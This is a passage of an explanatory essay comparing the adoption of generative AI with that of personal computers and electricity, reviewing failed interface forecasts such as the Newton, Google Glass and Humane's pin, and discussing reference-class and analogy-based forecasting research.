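More than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 from a commercial survey panel answered the survey online in August and November 2024. The economists weighted the answers to match the population in education, employment and other ways. People who join online panels may still be unusually keen on technology, so the economists checked their results against a Pew Research Center survey that had recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. In February 2024, 27 percent of Pew's respondents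 in the same age group said they had used ChatGPT, compared with 29 percent in the economists' survey later that year.

| | Computers, 1984 | Generative AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used it for their job | 25% | 27% |
| Adults who used it outside work | 5% | 34% |
| Adults who used it at all | 20% | 40% |

The computer figures date from three years after the release of the IBM PC, which Bick and colleagues treat as the first mass-market computer. The AI figures date from two years after the release of ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues say they chose these starting points partly by asking ChatGPT. If they had started from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular computers came out, computer adoption would look even slower.

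Early adopters of computers, like those of AI, were younger, better educated and better paid than other workers. But women were more likely than men to use computers at work in 1984, because so many secretaries used them, while men were more likely to use AI in 2024.

Bick and colleagues first concluded that AI was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. Because the order of the survey questions had changed, they later raised their estimate of the share of workers using AI in August 2024 from 28 to 33 percent. The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* therefore concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work too. That conclusion is fragile because the revision was larger than the original difference between AI and computers. The difference outside work is much too large for a similar revision to eliminate.

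The economists have repeated the survey every quarter. In their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share of adults using AI first passed 50 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and reached 61.8 percent a year later. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts the share at 60.8 percent for August 2026. Use at work fell more sharply, from 45 percent of workers in May to 40.5 percent in August. One quarter is too short to show whether people are giving up on AI at work, but growth is less steady than before.

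About half of American adults used a computer in 1997, according to ClickZ's *Computer, Internet Use Up Among Americans*. That makes it possible to compare how long each technology took to reach half of adults:

| Counting from | Computers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| A research breakthrough | 24 years (Alto, 1973) | 8 years (transformer, 2017) |
| A mass-market product | 16 years (IBM PC, 1981) | About 2.5 years (ChatGPT, 2022) |

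AI was about three times as fast by the first count and six times as fast by the second. The transformer is a loose match for the Alto because it was a method for building language programs, not a usable machine like the Alto. Google's conversational system LaMDA (2021) may be a closer match, and counting from it gives about four years.

The number of users worldwide has also grown quickly. In July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) adds that Facebook took six years to reach a billion, although it took more than eight counting from its start at Harvard in 2004. Even so, OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). By December 2026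 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million who paid, according to the Chinese news report *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from DoNews.

### Why people could start so quickly

The Alto needed more memory than ordinary buyers could afford in 1973, and computers remained a big purchase for most families long after that. The Associated Press (2001) reported that the average personal computer still cost $1,450 in 1997 and about $950 in 2001. Over those four years, the share of homes with a computer rose from 37 to 56 percent. Falling prices were only part of the reason. The internet had also given people a new use for computers.

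ChatGPT ran on devices people already had. In 2022, about 97 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access. Someone who heard about ChatGPT could try it a minute later, without paying or installing anything.

The survey results fit this explanation well. Employers paid for the computers at work, so workers could use either technology without buying it, and the rates of use at work were fairly similar. At home, where people had to buy their own computers, AI was almost seven times as common as computers had been. The internet, which required a modem and a subscription but often used a computer the family already owned, spread faster than computers and more slowly than AI.

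Besides being expensive, a home computer in 1984 was hard to learn, and many families had little use for one. AI also spread quickly because many people already had computers, smartphones and internet access.

About eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, so someone else has to pay for their computing, as Xerox did at PARC. If AI companies stopped offering free versions, some people would stop using them, whereas a family that had already bought a Macintosh could keep using it.

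### How much of their work people do with AI

The economists' survey counts anyone who says they use generative AI, whether all day or only to rewrite an occasional email. Business surveys measure something different. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

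All three figures can be right. Suppose nine firms have 5 employees each and a tenth has 500. Only the large firm uses AI, and only half of its staff use it. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, 46 percent of workers use it, and 92 percent of workers are at a firm that uses it. American workers are also concentrated in large firms. About 95 percent of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers.

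Only 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the week before the November 2025 survey. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used AI for 4.1 percent of all work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The August figure was 5.3 percent.

In the spring of 2026, workers estimated that AI was saving them 2.2 percent of all work hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over people who do and don't use AI. People may misjudge how long a job would have taken without AI, and an employer does not gain a full hour of output from an hour saved if the worker spends it on something less useful.

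Bick and his co-authors then asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they used AI for. In the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), they call AI use widespread but shallow. It reached at least a fifth of workers in more than 80 percent of occupations, but it reached a majority of the people doing a task in fewer than 3 percent of tasks. The highest share was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or to collect biological specimens from patients.

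In most occupations, some people use AI and others do not. Age, education and sex explain little of this difference. Experience with AI matters more. People who had used it for at least six months used it for more of their tasks.

### Why electricity took so long to pay off

Economists in the 1980s faced a similar puzzle. Businesses had bought many computers, but output per hour was growing slowly. *The Dynamo & the Computer* repeats Robert Solow's remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

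Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, thought electricity had followed the same pattern. His *Computer and Dynamo* compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric power. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but according to HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

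The explanation lies in how factories changed:

1. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines around the shaft, often on several floors.
2. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, the belts and the old arrangement. The work itself hardly changed.
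3. Later, owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then place machines in the order in which the work passed between them, put up simpler one-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

The last step brought the largest gains, but an owner with a working factory had little reason to tear it down. Managers and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories. American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* compares the United States with Britain and argues that technology alone does not explain the surge.

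Computers eventually helped too. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, more than 20 years after the first Alto and about 15 years after the IBM PC.

A new technology can make productivity look worse at first. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article written after David's death, explains that businesses spend time and money on learning and investment before either produces anything. Suppose an insurance company's staff spend a month teaching an AI agent the rules for handling claims. During that month the company pays the same wages but settles fewer claims, even if the agent later saves a lot of work.

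David's account is a good reason to expect some delay with AI, because offices also have to reorganize. If an insurer uses AI to write its letters faster but still sends each one to three managers for approval, customers may wait almost as long as before. But the 40 years are a poor guide to the length of the delay with AI. Part of the earlier delay came from buildings and machinery that lasted for decades, and an insurer can change its approval rules without replacing its building.

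### Whether AI will move at the pace of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. They compare it with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the spread of those products as separate stages. In slides on the argument, Narayanan also separates early adoption from adaptation, when people change what they do because of the technology. Each stage has its own speed. A company can release a better model overnight, but a hospital may need years to decide when doctors can rely on it, who checks the results and who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors are dangerous.

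They also distrust exam scores as a guide to economic effects, because the scores measure progress in AI methods rather than the usefulness of a product. The biology exam that impressed Bill Gates has this limitation, since biology teachers mostly do things other than answer exam questions.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the conclusion does not follow. AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that does not make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. This is a fair point about the logic, though it does not tell us how long the gradual stage will last.

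A more practical objection is that AI can do part of the adapting itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. An AI agent can write a program to connect two old databases, draft a new procedure and answer employees' questions about it, though the hospital would still have to decide who is liable. A company can also start using an agent before it replaces its old software. The models keep improving, so a firm that rejects an agent in January may find that a better one can do the job by the summer.

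Some of the 2026 evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Based on a common measure of what AI can do, 61 percent of medical secretaries would be expected to use it, but only about 17 percent did. Occupations centered on sensitive records use AI much less than such measures predict, according to the St. Louis Fed article. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares Europe with the United States and finds that AI use is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI. In the St. Louis Fed's May 2026 survey of firms in its region, 34 percent said that a small share of their employees used AI regularly, and another 25 percent were still testing it (*New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*).

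Other evidence suggests that many workers start using AI without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. About 71 percent of special education teachers and 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI for their jobs, roughly double what the usual measures predicted. People also find more uses for AI as they gain experience, which can happen without a decision by management.

The data on hours could support either side. The share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of about 54 percent. If most jobs won't change substantially until that share reaches a quarter, the timing depends on how it grows. It would reach a quarter in about 2032 if it kept growing by 54 percent every 21 months, but not until about 2041 if it kept adding 2.2 percentage points over the same interval. Two years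 of data are not enough to tell which projection is closer, and the drop in August 2026 fits neither.

The larger economic effects are not yet visible. *Mind the Gap* finds no clear evidence that employment has changed in the industries that use AI more. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but a fast change might also look this way in its first few years.

Hours of use may also become a worse measure as people hand more work to agents. If an accountant gives an agent a 40-minute job and goes to a meeting, they may remember only the two minutes it took to write the request. An office could then hand much of its work to agents while its staff reported spending less time on AI than before.

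## Interface changes that were forecast and did not happen

People remember PARC because its ideas succeeded. Since the 1980s, companies have promoted several other interfaces as the next great change in computing, and most failed. Someone who reasons only from PARC ignores these failures and will probably be too optimistic about the next interface.

### A talking assistant, a pen and a cartoon house

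In 1987 Apple made a short film called *Knowledge Navigator*, which drew on Alan Kay's ideas. A professor opens a folding tablet, and a software assistant appears on the screen as a man in a bow tie. The assistant reads out the professor's messages, finds research on deforestation in the Amazon and calls a colleague. Apple never sold this machine. An actor played the assistant, and no program of the time could have handled the professor's requests.

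Apple released the Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer operated with a pen, in August 1993 for $699. Apple promised that it would turn handwriting into text, but it made so many mistakes that the comic strip *Doonesbury* mocked it. Apple later improved the handwriting recognition, then discontinued the Newton in February 1998. GO, a startup that spent about $75 million on a pen-operated system, had already failed in 1994.

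Better recognition alone might not have saved the Newton. Palm's Pilot came out in 1996. It cost $299, fit in a shirt pocket and required people to learn a simplified alphabet. Palm sold more than a million in about 18 months. Its customers wanted a cheap way to carry their calendar and phone numbers, and they kept their PCs for everything else.

Microsoft Bob, released in March 1995 for about $100, took the Star's idea of familiar office objects further. Microsoft hoped to help beginners by replacing the Windows desktop with the rooms of a cartoon house, where characters such as a dog named Rover explained what to do. But Bob needed more memory than many home PCs had, and reviewers found it childish. Microsoft sold about 58,000 copies and gave up on it in early 1996. By then Windows 95 had made the ordinary desktop easier to use.

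### Speakers and glasses

In 2014 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, predicted that within five years at least half of all searches would use speech or images. The same year, Amazon released the Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa. By 2023 Amazon had sold more than 500 million devices with Alexa.

People bought smart speakers but used them mainly to play music, set timers and hear the weather. Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Microsoft withdrew its voice assistant, Cortana, from Windows in 2023.

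Voice assistants could turn speech into text fairly well, but they had to match the text to commands that programmers had prepared. Smart speakers also had no screen to list those commands, so people kept using the few they remembered.

Google Glass put a small display and a camera on a pair of glasses. Google began selling it to selected buyers in 2013 for $1,500 and presented it as a way to get information without taking out a phone. The battery ran down quickly. People nearby disliked not knowing whether the camera was recording them, and some bars banned it. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015 and ended a later version for businesses in March 2023.

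### The AI devices of 2024

Two startups tried to build new devices around LLMs. Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, sold a pin for $699 plus a required subscription of $24 a month. People wore the pin on their chest and spoke to it, and it could project text onto their palm. Humane hoped it would let people leave their phones behind.

Reviewers found the pin slow, prone to overheating and often wrong. The Verge reported that Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year but had shipped only about 10,000 by August 2024, and that returns were outpacing sales. In February 2025 HP bought most of the company's technology for $116 million, and the pins stopped working at the end of the month.

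The Rabbit r1 was a small orange device with a screen, and it cost $199. Rabbit promised an AI that would operate apps for its owner, but at launch it worked with only a handful of services. The company sold about 100,000 devices, and a few months later only a minority of buyers used theirs every day. The r1's software ran on Android, and a reporter got it working on an ordinary phone, which suggested that a separate device was unnecessary.

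### What came back

Several of these ideas returned later, after something that had held them back had changed.

| Idea | Early attempt | Later form | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that understands ordinary requests | *Knowledge Navigator*, 1987 | LLM chatbots and agents | LLMs can handle requests that no programmer anticipated |
| Writing on a flat screen | Newton, 1993 | iPad with Apple Pencil, 2015 | Better screens, and people could also type or use their fingers |
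| Glasses with a camera | Google Glass, 2013 | Ray-Ban Meta, 2023; more than 2 million sold by early 2025 | They looked like ordinary glasses and started at $299 |
| An AI that operates apps | Rabbit r1, 2024 | The agents of 2026 | Models became much better at using a screen |

The pen and the glasses returned as additions to the phone and the tablet but have not replaced them. Only the assistant can plausibly be called a new main interface, and most people use it on a device they already owned.

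The comebacks are also a reason not to treat a failure as final. In early 1983 the graphical interface would have counted as a failure, because its main product, the Xerox Star, was selling slowly.

### OpenAI's device

OpenAI is now making its own attempt. In May 2025 it agreed to buy io, the hardware company of Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Trade Secrets* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it was on track to unveil its first device in the second half of the year, according to *OpenAI计划2026年下半年发布首款硬件产品* (2026) from the Chinese portal 新浪网.

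In July, *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the device would be a movable speaker without a screen, which OpenAI would show in 2026 and sell in 2027. Later that month, OpenAI's Greg Brockman promised a "family of devices" but gave no release date, according to *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026).

In early December, details of the device were still coming from leaks. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026) relays a Bloomberg reporter's account that it will come out in 2027, is doughnut-shaped and about the size of a hockey puck, and may have moving parts. It will be built around ChatGPT Dots, which gives OpenAI's computer-using agent a personality. With permission, Dots can read its owner's email and calendar and spend their money. Like Microsoft Bob's talking dog, Dots is an assistant with a personality.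 It is much more capable, but nobody yet knows whether people will like it better.

Reported prices for OpenAI's speaker range from $200 to more than $300. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* gives the higher figure and says OpenAI is positioning the speaker as an "AI-first computer."

The technology writer 张 (2026), in *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光*, points out that companies have made speakers without screens for almost a decade and that most ended up being used for alarms and weather reports. He thinks the camera could make OpenAI's speaker different. Earlier speakers had to wait for someone to speak, but this one could detect what was happening in the room and offer help without being asked. But people would have to accept a machine that turns by itself and watches their home. Google Glass had a similar problem in public, and a speaker's owner may also have to persuade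 family and guests.

OpenAI has a better chance than Humane had, because its models are far better and more than a billion people already use ChatGPT. But those people can use ChatGPT on their phones, so the speaker has to offer something a phone doesn't, which the r1 failed to do. OpenAI seems to be allowing for that, since 张 also reports that the company has brought mass production of a phone forward to the first half of 2027.

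A lawsuit could delay the device for reasons unrelated to whether people want it. In July Apple accused OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking confidential information about hardware. OpenAI denied this but agreed in October not to use the disputed information while the case continues. On November 27 OpenAI filed counterclaims alleging that Apple had obtained its secrets and pressed shared suppliers to stop working for OpenAI. Apple denies those claims. The case is due in court in July 2027.

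### Counting the failures

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped design a school course on decision making. Members of his team expected to need 18 to 30 months to prepare their proposal, but the project took eight years. After they made these estimates, Kahneman asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had done. The colleague said that about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years.

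The story comes from *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), which argues that people treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The similar teams the colleague described formed a reference class, a set of comparable cases that shows how often something happens because it includes the failures.

SAS, which sells forecasting software, says in *Forecasting new products (Part 3)* (2014) that people ignore similar products that failed, or give them less weight than the successes, because they do not like to predict that their own product will flop.

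The following count of how often a forecast of the "next main interface" comes true is only meant to illustrate how a reference class works. The class contains two successes, the graphical interface and the touchscreen phone, and seven attempts that did not become the main interface: *Knowledge Navigator*, the Newton, Bob, voice assistants, Google Glass, Humane's pin and the Rabbit r1.

| Definition | Successes | Estimate |
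|---|---|---|
| Only the famous successes | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| All nine forecasts | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| All nine, but the four talking assistants count as one idea | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| All nine, and an interface succeeds if hundreds of millions of devices have it, even if it is not the main one | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| All nine, plus virtual reality headsets, motion sensors and the messaging bots of 2016 | 2 of 12 | 17% |
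| Only ideas that went on sale, and the first well-known product has to become the main interface | 0 of 8 | 0% |

The last estimate is zero because even the ideas that eventually succeeded first appeared in products that sold poorly. Examples are the Star and IBM's Simon, a 1994 touchscreen phone that sold about 50,000 units.

Every definition except the first, which leaves out all the failures, is useful for a reasonable question. The last row is the best guide to whether to invest in a particular startup. The rows in between are better for judging whether an idea will ever catch on, though some of the failures may return.

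Nine cases are also too few to give a precise success rate. Even if they were a random sample, two successes in nine would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent. They are not, because the seven failures are famous ones and a full list would contain many forgotten products. The count supports only the rough conclusion that most such forecasts fail.

Whoever defines the reference class can also steer the forecast toward the answer they want. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”*, a post on a project management site, calls the definition of similarity a foundational question that deserves more attention. *The Outside View’s Domain* mocks careless choices of reference class with an imaginary dialogue in which Plato argues that the dead return to life because sleepers wake up. When his companion objects that death and sleep are different,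 Plato accuses him of ignoring the research on forecasting.

A forecaster should also adjust the estimate for what is known about the particular case. ChatGPT has passed the stage at which Humane and Rabbit failed, but OpenAI's speaker has not.

### Do several cases work better than one?

Researchers have tested whether careful use of analogies improves forecasts. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and asked them to choose how each had ended from a list of three to six possible outcomes. In one conflict, an upstream country had built a dam and its neighbor was threatening to bomb it.

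Some experts simply used their judgment. Others followed a procedure:

1. They listed as many similar conflicts as they could.
2. They rated how similar each one was to the conflict in question, from 0 to 10.
3. They matched each one's outcome to an outcome on the list.
4. The researchers took the outcome of the highest-rated conflict as the forecast.

The working paper *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared experts' forecasts of how eight conflicts would end. Experts who used only their judgment averaged 32 percent correct over 106 forecasts, and those who used the structured procedure averaged 46 percent over 97. Guessing at random would have been right 28 percent of the time. The procedure did better than judgment alone in seven of the eight conflicts. The largest gain was in the dispute over the dam, where it was right 92 percent of the time compared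 with 50 percent.

Forecasts from experts who thought of two or more analogies were 56 percent accurate, compared with 38 percent for those who thought of only one. Accuracy reached 60 percent when experts with two or more analogies also had direct experience of the closest case, though only 23 forecasts met both conditions. Experts who had worked longer in conflict management were no more accurate.

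This does not prove that counting more cases improved the forecasts. When Green and Armstrong pooled everyone's analogies and chose the most common outcome, accuracy fell to 40 percent. Experts who can name several similar conflicts may know more about such conflicts. The researchers also did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and eight conflicts are a small sample.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes another study by the same pair, in which the experts' 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and their 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41 percent of the time.

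Conflicts are also quite different from new technologies. A closer test for interfaces comes from Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, who used 23 older electronic products to forecast American sales of 21 newer ones, including smartphones and digital cameras. They used the Bass model, which divides customers into people who buy on their own initiative and people who copy others:

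new buyers in a year = (*p* + *q* × *Y*/*m*) × (*m* − *Y*).

Here *m* is the number of people who will eventually buy the product, *Y* is the number who already have, *p* measures independent buying and *q* measures copying. Suppose 20 million of an eventual 100 million customers already own a product, *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.4. The model then predicts (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.2) × 80 million, or 8 million new buyers.

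A product not yet on sale has no sales figures for estimating *p* and *q*, so the researchers used the values from older products. The errors below are percentages of each new product's average annual sales.

| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error |
|---|---|
| One older product, chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar older product | 65% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Average of all 23 | 53% |
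| The best single older product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |

Using several products helped, but using more than five or six added little. Choosing the most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random, which weakens any defense of an analogy that relies on listing resemblances. Even the 53 percent error understates what a real forecaster would face, because Goodwin and colleagues estimated *m* from sales that the forecaster could not have known.

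They also found that copying had become stronger over time, so estimates based on older products tended to understate how fast newer ones spread. AI's rapid adoption is consistent with that.

The test had its own selection effect. Goodwin and colleagues excluded older products with fewer than five annual sales figures, because the model does not work well with so little data. A product like Humane's pin, which lasted less than a year, could not have been one of their 23 products.

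Research on business decisions also supports using several cases. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that private equity investors did better with a reference class than with a few analogies they already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what seems to be the same experiment. The investors first expected a current investment to return about 50 percent. They then compared it with similar investments and saw that their estimate was more than double what those had returned.

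Lovallo and colleagues also forecast how much money films would make. According to McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, people saw only a poster and a one- or two-line description of each film, and rated how similar it was to 40 others. Forecasts based on these ratings were better than those from regression, the usual statistical approach. The head of a major film studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he typically used one comparable film and had never used more than two.

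Film studios and investors have more past cases to learn from than people who forecast interfaces. Hundreds of films come out every year and their earnings are public within months, whereas the main way of using a computer has changed only a few times since the 1960s. Reference classes for interfaces will therefore always be small, and their members will differ in important ways.

### What a single case is good for

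Single analogies sometimes produce good forecasts. When satellite television was new, managers had to decide whether its subscriptions would grow like sales of color televisions in the 1960s or like cable subscriptions in the 1980s. They chose cable, and Goodwin and colleagues say the results were promising, although the test covered only five observations. The managers had a specific reason to choose cable, because both services charged households in a similar way for similar programs.

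Steve Jobs also drew on precedent when he introduced the iPhone in 2007, presenting its touchscreen as the successor to the Macintosh's mouse and the iPod's click wheel. He was right, but Apple had built a working phone that people could try, which was better evidence than the comparison.

A single case can suggest possibilities and questions even when it isn't enough to estimate the odds. Green and Armstrong recall that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, partly because a similar port at Milford Haven in Wales seemed safe. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Officials could not have estimated the likelihood of an accident from one port, but it could have led them to ask what would happen if a tanker hit the rocks at Eastport.

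PARC's researchers did not think of the spreadsheet, which is a good reason for an AI company to ask which jobs its own employees never do. The company can check the answer by watching its customers, so the question is worth asking even if no other laboratory ever made the same mistake.

Forecasters who use a reference class can also miss a cause that is clear from one well-understood case. In 1973 Xerox would have learned almost nothing from counting earlier attempts to sell personal computers. Lampson based his forecast on the falling price of chips, which he could check every year.
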